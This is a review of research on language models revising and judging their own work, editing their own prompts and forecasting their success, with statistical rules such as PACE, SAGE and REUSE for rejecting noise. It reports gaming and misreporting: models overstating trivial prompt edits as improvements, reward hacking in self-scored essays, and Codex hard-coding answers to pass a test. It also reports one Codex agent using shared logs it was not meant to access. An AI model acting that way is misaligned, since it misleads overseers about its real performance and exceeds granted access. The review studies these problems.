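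3. If the feedback indicates that the draft needs no more work, or the loop has reached its limit, the loop stops and returns the latest draft.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites the draft, with all the earlier drafts and feedback in its prompt, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The model's assessment of its progress matters most in step 3, where it can end the loop. Returning the latest draft makes sense only if rewriting rarely makes a draft worse. On one task, inventing acronyms, quality rose and fell between rounds, so the model scored several aspects of each draft to help select the final one.

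In the first tests of the procedure, by Madaan and colleagues, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all improved substantially on most of the seven tasks. When the task was to make programs run faster, the average share of programs the models sped up rose from 22.0% in first drafts to 27.0%, 27.9% and 28.8% after one, two and three rounds of revision.

The exception was maths, where no model gained more than 0.2 percentage points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its mistakes. The gains exceeded 5% when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

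### Using the correct answers to decide when to stop

Other early methods, such as RCI and Reflexion, seemed to produce large gains in reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that these methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop. A program checked each draft, and the model revised only the wrong ones.

A simple formula shows why this flatters the results. Let $a$ be the share of drafts that are right, $d$ the share of wrong drafts that the model changes, $c$ the share of those changes that produce the right answer, and $h$ the share of right drafts that the model spoils. One round of revision then changes accuracy by

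$$\Delta = (1-a)\,d\,c - a\,h.$$

If the program keeps every correct draft, $h$ is zero and accuracy cannot fall, so even random guessing would look like self-correction. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly and replaces each wrong answer with a random choice from the other three options. Its accuracy would rise by 0.2 × ⅓, or almost 7 percentage points, without any ability to judge its own work.

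Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of revision with and without this protection.

| Model and test | First draft | Correct answers decide when to stop | Two rounds without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

The prompt may explain some of the decline, because asking the models to find problems with their answers implies that there are some. With more neutral prompts, GPT-4 Turbo still didn't improve, but it lost at most three percentage points (six of the 200 questions) after two rounds.

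Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in a Self-Refine task that involved writing text with a long list of words. The first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which were missing. In the original experiment, revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the list from 44.0% to 67.0%. With a clearer first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

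### When the revision is worse

Those experiments used models from 2023. Newer reasoning models write out long chains of thought in which they can check and reconsider their work, but a bad draft can still mislead them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models one or two wrong drafts and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem. On maths problems, most of the models were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than when they saw no draft.

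The losses varied greatly between models. On four sets of competition problems, a single wrong draft lowered the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by 27 to 38 points. For GPT-5, the effect ranged from a one-point gain to a six-point loss. The four sets contained only 60 problems in total, which the researchers selected because good open models solved them only some of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, whether they were right or wrong. Its accuracy gradually fell, so it would have been wrong, on average, to assume that each revision was an improvement. When the same model instead answered each problem many times from scratch and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose steadily.

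Recognizing that a draft is wrong does not always help. Models still did worse than with no draft when the prompt told them that the draft was incorrect. GPT-OSS-20B did worse even after correctly rejecting the draft itself. Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than with no draft.

The Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, suggests why. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. After seeing a failed attempt, the models produced trees that were more like the failed one than those they produced without seeing it, so they kept part of the reasoning even though they had rejected the answer. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error raised its accuracy on one set of problems from 17.5% to 40.6% when it saw a wrong draft, compared with 51.9% when it saw no draft. However, the model then made less use of correct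 drafts.

People gained more from revising their answers than models did in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026). Each person or model chose which of four explanations matched an answer to a maths problem, then had a chance to reconsider. People's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5-mini's from 96.8% to 96.4%, though GPT-5-mini had little room to improve.

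Five older models in the same study changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could detect some of their errors. They could still fail to improve, as the formula above shows. If 80% of a model's answers are right, and it changes half of the wrong ones but only 5% of the right ones, it is ten times as likely to change a wrong answer. But if only a third of its changes to wrong answers produce right ones, its accuracy falls, because it gains 3.3 percentage points from those corrections and loses 4 from changing right answers.

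The prompt's wording may also have encouraged needless changes, because it presented the first answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. On a second task, rating the sentiment of film reviews, revision made all five older models less accurate, but accuracy fell less with a neutral prompt.

Some recent methods improve answers without outside feedback. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes small models that explicitly criticise their answers and keep correcting mistakes over several rounds, while changing few right answers to wrong ones. In *From Stages to States* (2026), a revision procedure designed for models that handle both images and text improved their results by up to about 5%, mostly in the early rounds. However, a model can't infer that an answer is better just from having revised it.

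### When the judge cannot see the difference

A loop could tolerate bad revisions if the model reliably kept the better version. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested a similar ability by having models answer each question several times and then choose their best answer. In 54 of 56 experiments, the chosen answers were not reliably better than answers picked at random from the same set.

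LLaMA-3 70B scored 77.7% on school maths when its answers were picked at random and 78.8% when it chose among them itself. On trivia, the small LLaMA-2 7B fell from 37.1% with random picks to 20.2% with its own choices. These results don't prove that the models had no ability to choose. Even a perfect judge can't beat a random pick when all of a model's answers to a question are right or all are wrong, which limited the possible gain. The experiment also compared separate attempts, not a draft with its revision.

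In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tracked how a model scored essays over successive revisions. Reward hacking means raising a score without raising the quality it is supposed to measure. The researchers started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and a second copy rewrote it. They repeated this five times, using GPT-3.5 for both roles in some runs and GPT-4 in others.

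Twenty-three paid markers, all humanities graduates or humanities teachers, marked the essays by the same criteria to check the judge's marks. Three of them marked each version, and nobody saw more than one version from the same run.

GPT-3.5 and the human markers gave the original essays similar scores. Over successive rewrites, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only in grammar and punctuation. In the other areas, the human markers saw no further improvement after the first rewrite, or thought the later versions were worse. Subtracting GPT-3.5's first score from its last would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement.

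When another copy of GPT-3.5 marked each version of the essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. This suggests that the model could judge essays, but that seeing its past, which a checkpoint can't do, made its judgement worse.

Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the conversation each role could see. When the judge and author both saw one earlier round, the judge's scores clearly differed from the human scores, and the gap grew when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant, so the amount of history alone can't explain the inflated scores. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the marking criteria in the same way. But each setting had only 23 essays, so there could still be a real gap when the histories differ.

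GPT-4 also scored its answers higher than the human markers did, but the markers' scores rose for later versions too, so GPT-4's scores at least moved in the right direction.

In one published run, the marks followed the text only loosely. The first rewrite mostly paraphrased the original essay, yet its mark for detail rose from 5 to 8. Two rounds later, the author returned an essay that appears unchanged, and the mark for detail fell from 9 to 7.

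### When the judge prefers it because it is a revision

The judge in that conversation knew it was marking revisions, and this knowledge may itself raise a score. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, call this refinement-aware bias. In their invented example, an original answer scores 6, the revision scores 7 on its own, and the revision scores 8 when shown with the original. One point of the apparent two-point gain comes from the revised text, and the other comes from the judge seeing that it is a revision.

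In an even simpler test, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, left the answer unchanged but added a sentence claiming that someone had carefully revised it. Any systematic change in the score must come from that claim. They tested this and six other irrelevant cues, such as the supposed opinions of other reviewers, on seven AI judges. Across the cues, unflattering information lowered scores sharply, while flattering information had a narrower range of effects, so a claimed revision may raise scores only modestly.

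Refinement-aware bias could explain part of the result with the essays, but the judge could also see its own earlier advice and may have rewarded the author for following it, whether or not the advice was good.

A model might also have the opposite bias and defend its first draft. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four mid-sized models for this. They took 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as writing in capitals, and offered a correction to each that a program had confirmed. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the corrections, while models that hadn't written them rejected 20.4%. The difference was within the range of chance, so the test found no sign of models defending their own work. But because every correction was good, a model that accepted any change would have scored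 perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models could tell a good revision from a bad one.

### Feedback from outside the model

Even very limited outside feedback can help. When Tao and colleagues told their five older models whether each first answer was right, all five scored higher than when they revised unaided, by 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Much of the gain came from keeping answers that were already right. The models corrected 17% to 41% of their wrong answers, while choosing at random from the other three options would have corrected 33%. More specific feedback may help more, since *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) reports that models can fix a mistake once they are told where it is.

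Feedback that relies on knowing the correct answer is mostly useful for research, because nobody needs a model to solve a problem they already have the answer to. Feedback from running a program, however, is available in ordinary use. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave seven models the raw error messages from their own code. The hardest errors to repair were failed assertions, which occur when a program runs but a check on its results fails. Repairing a program worked better than writing a new one for some models but not for others.

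Feedback from tools doesn't guarantee progress. In *Instruct-of-Reflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 with CRITIC, a method that lets a model check its answers with tools such as a program that runs code. Accuracy rose steadily when the scoring counted only corrections of wrong answers. When it also counted right answers that the model had changed to wrong ones, accuracy was unstable and sometimes fell, though it fluctuated less than without tools.

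*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used writing tasks that a program can check perfectly, to separate the quality of the feedback from the model's ability to use it. A text might need an exact word count, or have to include or avoid certain phrases. After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them all.

| Model | Average success rate |
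|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

The best models almost always succeeded, but many others failed even though they had exact information about what was wrong. Differences in the first drafts don't explain this. When revising the same drafts to a required length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76% of cases and the larger Qwen3 14B in only 17%. Failing models often returned to an earlier draft word for word, after which they were much less likely to recover.

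In these tasks, a model can report its progress accurately by repeating the program's result. An agent that rewrites its own instructions rarely has such an exact check, because new instructions affect only later tasks, where results also vary by chance.

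## When an agent rewrites its own instructions, can it tell a gain from noise?

A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives at the start of every conversation. To find out whether an edit to its own system prompt helped, an agent has to try the old and new prompts on some tasks and compare the results. Because these results vary by chance, a useless edit will sometimes look like an improvement.

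### Six models editing their own prompts

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to edit their own prompts: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each run started from an empty prompt and repeated the same cycle:

1. The model reads its current prompt and drafts a new one.
2. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that uses the draft.
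3. It writes down what it found.
4. It either abandons the draft or commits it, which makes it the current prompt.
5. It starts again, or declares that no further change would help and stops.

Stroganov set no goal in some runs and told the model to make itself happier in others. In the rest, Stroganov told it to create a better version of itself and left it to decide what "better" meant. Each combination of model and goal had three runs, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Most runs could go up to 20 versions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101.

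Both Claude models stopped revising on their own in every run, after about three versions on average, while GPT-4o did so in only one of nine runs. Claude Opus 4.5 also discarded 72% of its drafts, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. In the runs aimed at improvement, GPT-4o held 531 test conversations but never put exactly the same question to two versions of its prompt while deciding between them, so it had almost no direct comparisons.

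The models often described tiny edits in grand terms. In one run, the 18th version of Grok-4's prompt differed from the 17th only by adding "health literacy" to a list. Grok-4 wrote that the new prompt "represents a genuine step forward in making Grok a more health-conscious assistant". It cited several test conversations as support, but even if it reported them accurately, a few conversations could hardly show the effect of two added words. GPT-4o called its 50th version a "remarkable evolution", although it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels, such as "Adaptive" for "Dynamic".

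### A blind comparison of old and new versions

Since a small edit can still matter, Stroganov also compared the answers that the prompts produced. For a sample of committed changes from the improvement runs, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and if its choice changed when the answers swapped places, Stroganov counted the two as indistinguishable. The audit covered five models because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.

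| Model | New version better | Old version better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The models had committed every one of these changes, yet the new version won only 18 of the 76 comparisons and the old version won 16. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but five of its seven wins came from its first prompts, which Stroganov compared with an empty prompt. In the six comparisons that tested later edits by the two Claude models, the new version was better in two, worse in two and indistinguishable in two. Even first prompts did not reliably help, beating an empty prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons across the five models and losing in 5.

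GPT-5.1's edits to its own prompts seem to have made its answers worse. The prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 by the 20th version, and when GPT-5.1 judged the results, it repeatedly chose the shorter, more concrete answers that the old prompts had produced. It had not detected this difference while editing. Still, if the old and new versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the audit's 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time, so the audit doesn't establish that the edits did harm.

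The result for GPT-4o is also less clear than it looks. In 20 comparisons, GPT-4o never picked the same answer in both orders. A judge choosing at random would have done so about half the time, so GPT-4o must have chosen almost entirely by position. It could therefore have missed real differences between the answers, but it still had no sound basis for preferring any of the new versions it had committed.

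Stroganov then searched 631 of the models' notes, which recorded their test results and their reasons for committing a change or stopping. No model considered in these notes that a difference between two versions might be due to chance, and none repeated a test to see whether the result would hold. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to doubting itself, asking in several runs, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?" GPT-5.1 praised a draft for warning users about small samples but never applied the warning to its own tests. The search used a list of expressions, so it could have missed unusual wording.

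The study is small, and the models judged their own answers without an outside standard such as a benchmark. Newer models have since replaced all six, and some may be more careful.

### Why "keep it if the score rose" misleads

Many self-editing agents have an outside standard, a small set of questions with known answers. They usually test each new version on these questions and keep it if the score rises. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) points out that this rule produces false commits, which are changes the agent keeps even though they did not improve its true performance.

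Suppose the old and new versions are equally good, but on a test of 40 questions there are 8 that only one of them answers correctly. Each of these 8 questions is equally likely to favour either version. The new version scores strictly higher if it wins at least five of them, and the probability of that is

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}+\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{56+28+8+1}{256}\approx 36\%.$$

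If the agent tries 20 such changes and both versions answer afresh each time, it will make about seven false commits on average. Its log will then list about seven improvements, each backed by a higher score, although the agent is no better than when it started.

A larger test doesn't solve this. If the two versions differ on 80 questions out of 400, the new one scores higher about 46% of the time, which is more often than on a smaller test because exact ties are rarer. But leads due to chance are a smaller share of the questions, so the agent is less likely to accept a version that is much worse.

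Chance differences between test runs can be sizeable. When Xu and colleagues tested their unchanged copy of Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 maths problems, on the second run it solved six problems it had missed on the first and missed nine it had solved. When two versions have close scores, one answer per question from each is therefore too little evidence to tell which is better.

### Betting on the new version

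ZayxShawn's alternative, PACE, treats each proposed change as a series of bets that the new version is better. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.

1. Both versions answer the same question.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, the wealth stays the same.
3. If only the new version is right, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5. If only the old version is right, it is multiplied by 0.5.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the agent accepts the change. If the questions run out first, it rejects the change.

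With $E$ for the wealth and $w$ equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the update in step 3 is

$$E \leftarrow E \times \big(1 + \lambda(2w-1)\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

When the two versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, and the bet is fair:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5 = 1.$$

The average wealth then stays at 1 however long the betting goes on. If the new version is worse, the average falls.

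This limits how often a useless change can reach 20. Suppose it does so with probability $p$, and the agent stops betting when it does. Those cases alone contribute at least $20p$ to the average wealth. The average is at most 1 and wealth can't be negative, so $20p \le 1$ and $p$ is at most 5%. The general result is called Ville's inequality. Because of it, the agent can check its wealth after every question and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good.

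Eight straight wins are enough to accept a change, because $1.5^8$ is about 25.6, but seven are not, because $1.5^7$ is only about 17.1. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins, and with three losses it needs 13. In the example with eight differing questions, the new version would have to win all eight. A version that is only as good as the old one has a 1 in 256 chance of doing that, so the false-commit rate falls from 36% to 0.4%.

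But PACE can miss real improvements. Suppose the new version has a 75% chance of winning each of the eight questions, which corresponds to a gain of ten percentage points on the whole test. The simple rule would accept it 89% of the time and PACE only 10% of the time. An agent would need many more questions to detect gains of this size reliably.

### PACE against the simple rule

ZayxShawn compared the two rules on small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) that answered school maths problems. A separate model proposed one edit to the prompt per round. The rules used a test of 40 questions, and ZayxShawn used 120 new questions to check whether each accepted change had really helped.

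In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it would bring one large gain. The second experiment had no large gain to find, and the models' answers varied at random.

| Experiment | Model size | Changes kept per run, simple rule | Share of these that were false | Changes kept per run, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large gain available | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 |
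| One large gain available | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 |
| No large gain available | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 |
| No large gain available | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 |
| No large gain available | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 |

In every run of the first experiment, PACE kept the real improvement and nothing else. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules ended with about the same accuracy because the simple rule also found the large gain. In the second experiment, the simple rule lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about five points. For the two larger models, any effect on accuracy could have been due to chance. So the false commits often did little damage, but they made up most of the changes that the simple rule recorded as improvements.

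An ordinary paired test, which compares the versions question by question but evaluates the result only at the end, did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from pairing the answers and requiring strong evidence. The betting mainly reduces the number of test questions by allowing PACE to stop early. In the first experiment, PACE used about 18% fewer questions than the simple rule.

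PACE's 5% limit applies to each change separately, not to a whole run, so an agent that tries 200 useless changes could accept up to ten on average. PACE also can't detect a loss of ability on tasks the test questions don't cover. Its proof assumes each change is independent of the questions used to test it, which may not hold if the agent has seen its earlier scores on those questions.

### Counting what an edit breaks

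An agent's total score can rise even when it loses abilities it already had. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit a skill document, a reusable set of instructions for a type of task. On two of their five benchmarks, edits accepted under the simple rule made the agent fail between 27% and 46% of the questions it could previously answer. The score still rose each time because the agent gained more correct answers than it lost.

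SAGE, their alternative, counts the questions that an edit fixes as wins, $w$, and those that it breaks as losses, $\ell$. It accepts the edit only if all of these conditions hold:

- $w > \lambda\ell$, where $\lambda$ is at least 1. If $\lambda$ is 2, for example, the edit must fix more than two questions for each one it breaks.
- The split between wins and losses would be unlikely to arise by chance if the edit brought no real gain after this weighting.
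- The losses make up no more than a chosen share of the questions that the old version could answer.

When wins and losses count equally, the second condition uses the same calculation as the example with 40 questions. Eight wins and no losses pass, but five wins and three losses do not, because an equally good version does at least that well 36% of the time.

An edit with seven wins and one loss would pass SAGE's test at the 5% level, because a version only as good as the original does that well just 3.5% of the time. In PACE, the same record would bring the wealth to only about 8.5, well short of the threshold of 20. PACE requires more evidence because it lets the agent stop after any question, while SAGE tests the edit once, after the agent has answered the whole set.

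Wang and colleagues tested SAGE with DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6, which are much newer than the models used in the PACE experiments. The same system proposed the edits under both rules. SAGE broke a smaller share of solved questions than the simple rule in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same share in the other. The final scores are better evidence, because a rule that rejected every edit would break no solved questions. SAGE's final scores were higher in all 20 combinations, by an average of 8.7 points.

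Comparing the versions question by question accounted for 6.2 of those points, and adding the statistical test brought another 2.5. Wang and colleagues give only one score per combination, without an uncertainty range, but the same method is unlikely to come out ahead 20 times out of 20 by chance. Like PACE, SAGE limits the error of each comparison but not of the whole run, and it reuses the same questions throughout.

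### Reusing the same test

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed a rule called REUSE for agents that must use a single test many times. The agent learns only whether the rule accepted a change, not its scores or which questions it got wrong, so it has little information for tailoring later changes to the test.

Even these decisions reveal something about the questions, so REUSE allows for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. If the agent proposes $K$ changes per round and the rule has accepted $p$ of them before round $t$, the number of possible sequences is

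$$\binom{t-1}{p}K^p.$$

With eight proposals per round and two changes accepted before round 10, there are 2,304 possible sequences of accepted changes. REUSE divides its 5% allowance for error among these sequences, the rounds and the proposals. In round 10, a change would therefore need about 30 wins and no losses to pass. That is hardly possible with 40 questions, but Sun and colleagues used at least 2,000.

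In their experiment, Qwen2.5-7B proposed changes to a program that classified land by forest type. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the researchers used 50,000 separate examples to judge the true effect of each accepted change. The table gives the results of 30 runs with a 2,000-example test.

| Rule | Changes kept per run | False commits in all 30 runs | True gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the proposal with the highest score, if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
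| Test each proposal at the 5% level, much as PACE does | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| Divide the 5% equally among all proposals in the run | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

REUSE probably did better than an equal division because it uses more of its allowance in the early rounds, when the possible gains are larger. But the simplest rule raised accuracy just as much, despite making 75 false commits. Those false commits may be acceptable if the agent only needs a good final program, but not if it has to report which changes helped, because about one in five of the changes it kept did not. When the test grew to 10,000 examples, the simplest rule still made 71 false commits.

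### Leaving the decision to the model

With PACE, SAGE and REUSE, a program decides whether to keep a change, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether a gain is noise. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes another automatic check, for agents working on aerospace control problems. The check first measures how much the score of an unchanged design varies between random starting points. A gain counts only if, on new starting points, it is larger than this variation.

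In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) left the final decision to the model but gave it the statistics it needed. They let Qwen3.5 models edit their own parameters by writing code, without any training. A model could run its old and edited versions on the same practice problems. The software then reported the average difference in accuracy and its standard error, which indicates how much that difference might vary by chance. Before each final decision, the software also tested the edit once on problems the model couldn't use while editing.

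In its first eight sessions of this kind, the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit five times. Two of the three edits it submitted brought statistically significant gains on 490 new problems, and the better one raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. This model could use evidence about noise to judge whether it had improved, at least when the software collected that evidence for it.

Smaller models from the same family had similar tools, but not the extra test before the decision, and they used the tools poorly. The 4-billion-parameter model ran 17 tests and kept adding edits that had failed before withdrawing them all. The 9-billion-parameter model ran 18 tests and still submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Noise can't explain a fall that large, so the model failed to act on its test results. Each result comes from a single session.

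### When the score rises through memorisation

A statistical test guards against luck, but a score can also improve reliably for the wrong reason. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which an agent changes a program, measures its score and keeps the change if the score improves. The task came from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. Given an error-prone transcript, the program had to identify which verses a person had recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that weren't recitations. The score added up the errors on these tasks, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

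The researchers compared Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs, each limited to an hour or 30 experiments. Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007, which looks like a tenfold advantage for Codex.

Much of that advantage came from memorisation. Codex's three programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program had an entry linking a single garbled transcript to its correct verse. The agents could see the correct answers because the software printed them in its report of each program's mistakes. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and declined to write special cases for individual recordings.

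PACE would not have prevented this kind of false commit. A memorised answer wins its question every time and needn't cause any losses, so an edit that memorised eight answers could record eight wins and no losses. The improvement on the test would be real, but it wouldn't carry over to new recordings.

In a second study, the researchers set aside 107 of the 258 recordings as a held-out test and told both agents about it. They also removed the correct answers from the error reports and gave each run its own isolated copy of the files. Codex no longer wrote any verse numbers into its programs. Because the researchers made these changes together, the study can't show which one stopped the memorisation.

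The agents' own scores still overstated how well the programs worked. Two of Codex's programs had an error of about 0.008 on the recordings used for development but between 0.079 and 0.087 on the held-out ones, about ten times larger. Both were still far better than an empty program, so a report that they had improved would have been correct. But Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that Codex's long effort to reduce the development error from about 0.08 to 0.007 did not improve the programs' performance on new recordings.

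It did no harm either. The researchers had expected Codex's programs to do worse than Claude's on held-out recordings, but Codex's programs had a lower error in identifying and splitting verses, at 0.085 compared with 0.121. Their average total score was worse, at 0.251 compared with 0.121, because one program mistook a recording of something else for a recitation. Only two of the held-out recordings were not recitations, so this mistake added 0.5 to that program's score.

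In an early attempt at the second study, a Codex agent found logs from the first study and another agent's unfinished program through the project's shared version history, though it wasn't meant to use either. The researchers discarded that run and started each later one from a fresh copy without the shared history or the held-out recordings.

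## Do agents judge their chances better as they work?

An agent fixing a bug learns what the code looks like, whether its first idea worked and which tests still fail. If it notices how the work is going, its forecasts of success should become more accurate. Each new forecast implies a judgement about whether the agent's prospects have changed, and researchers can check the forecasts against the outcome. Getting further with a task doesn't mean the agent has become more capable, because the model is the same at the end as at the start.

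Good forecasts have a recognisable pattern. Suppose an agent will solve four of ten tasks and at first has no idea which. It should forecast 40% for each. As evidence comes in, its forecasts for those four should rise towards 100% and the others should fall towards 0%, but the average should stay at 40%. If $p_t$ is a well-calibrated forecast at step $t$, then at every step

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = P(\text{success}).$$

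Only the gap between the two groups should grow. If an agent's average forecast steadily rises or falls, its forecasts must have been wrong at the beginning, at the end or both.

### Earning more by declining work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on models' forecasts of their own success. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before starting any work, and attempted the tasks separately. All of them overestimated their success rate, though most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at telling which tasks they would solve, but there was no such trend among the Llama and GPT models. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that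 a model could not solve the task before making its forecast.

In the second experiment, each model received nine contracts in a row, each for a Python task that paid one dollar for a correct solution and cost one dollar for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result, and all of this stayed in its context for the next contract. Half the tasks were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

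Across 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more work. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of what it was offered, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing. But Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, and those of GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models rose only slightly.

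An invented example shows how profit can rise without better discrimination. A model makes these forecasts for eight contracts:

| Tasks | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Four solvable tasks | 95%, 85%, 80%, 65% |
| Four unsolvable tasks | 90%, 75%, 70%, 60% |

If the model accepts every contract where it forecasts a chance of success above 50%, it takes all eight and earns nothing. If it accepts only those with forecasts of at least 80%, it takes three solvable tasks and one unsolvable one, and earns two dollars. The forecasts and the AUROC of 0.69 are the same in both cases. The model can already tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones to some extent, but this earns it nothing when it accepts them all.

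The models' forecasts fell much less than their acceptance rates. Barkan and colleagues explain this by risk aversion. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was above 50%. The models used a fairly consistent threshold, but they behaved as if a loss mattered more than a gain of the same size. A modest fall in confidence could therefore push many contracts below the threshold.

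Feedback within a context can improve an agent's decisions, but this experiment provides little evidence about self-knowledge. The prompt stated that past failures showed overconfidence and that the models should be more careful, so they did not have to draw that lesson themselves. The original set also contained only tasks that every tested model had solved or that every one had failed, so a model could choose well just by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general. Several models did get better at choosing contracts over the nine rounds, but nobody asked them whether they had improved.

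### A forecast after every step

The third experiment tests most directly whether models' forecasts improve as they work. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of succeeding. They gave a final estimate after submitting their solution.

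Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call, though Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with a task. GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one to become much less overconfident. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose in the early steps because their confidence grew faster on the tasks they would solve than on the tasks they would fail. AUROC then fell below its starting value as their confidence on the second group caught up. Perhaps every completed step looked like progress, whether or not it led towards a working repair.

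### Doubt about good and bad work alike

Confidence moved in the opposite direction in a study by Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A separate agent, using the same model as the working agent, forecast the working agent's chances of success. It could read files but not run tests, and it based its forecast on the task alone, the record of the work so far, or the finished solution.

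The table gives the average forecast, with its AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
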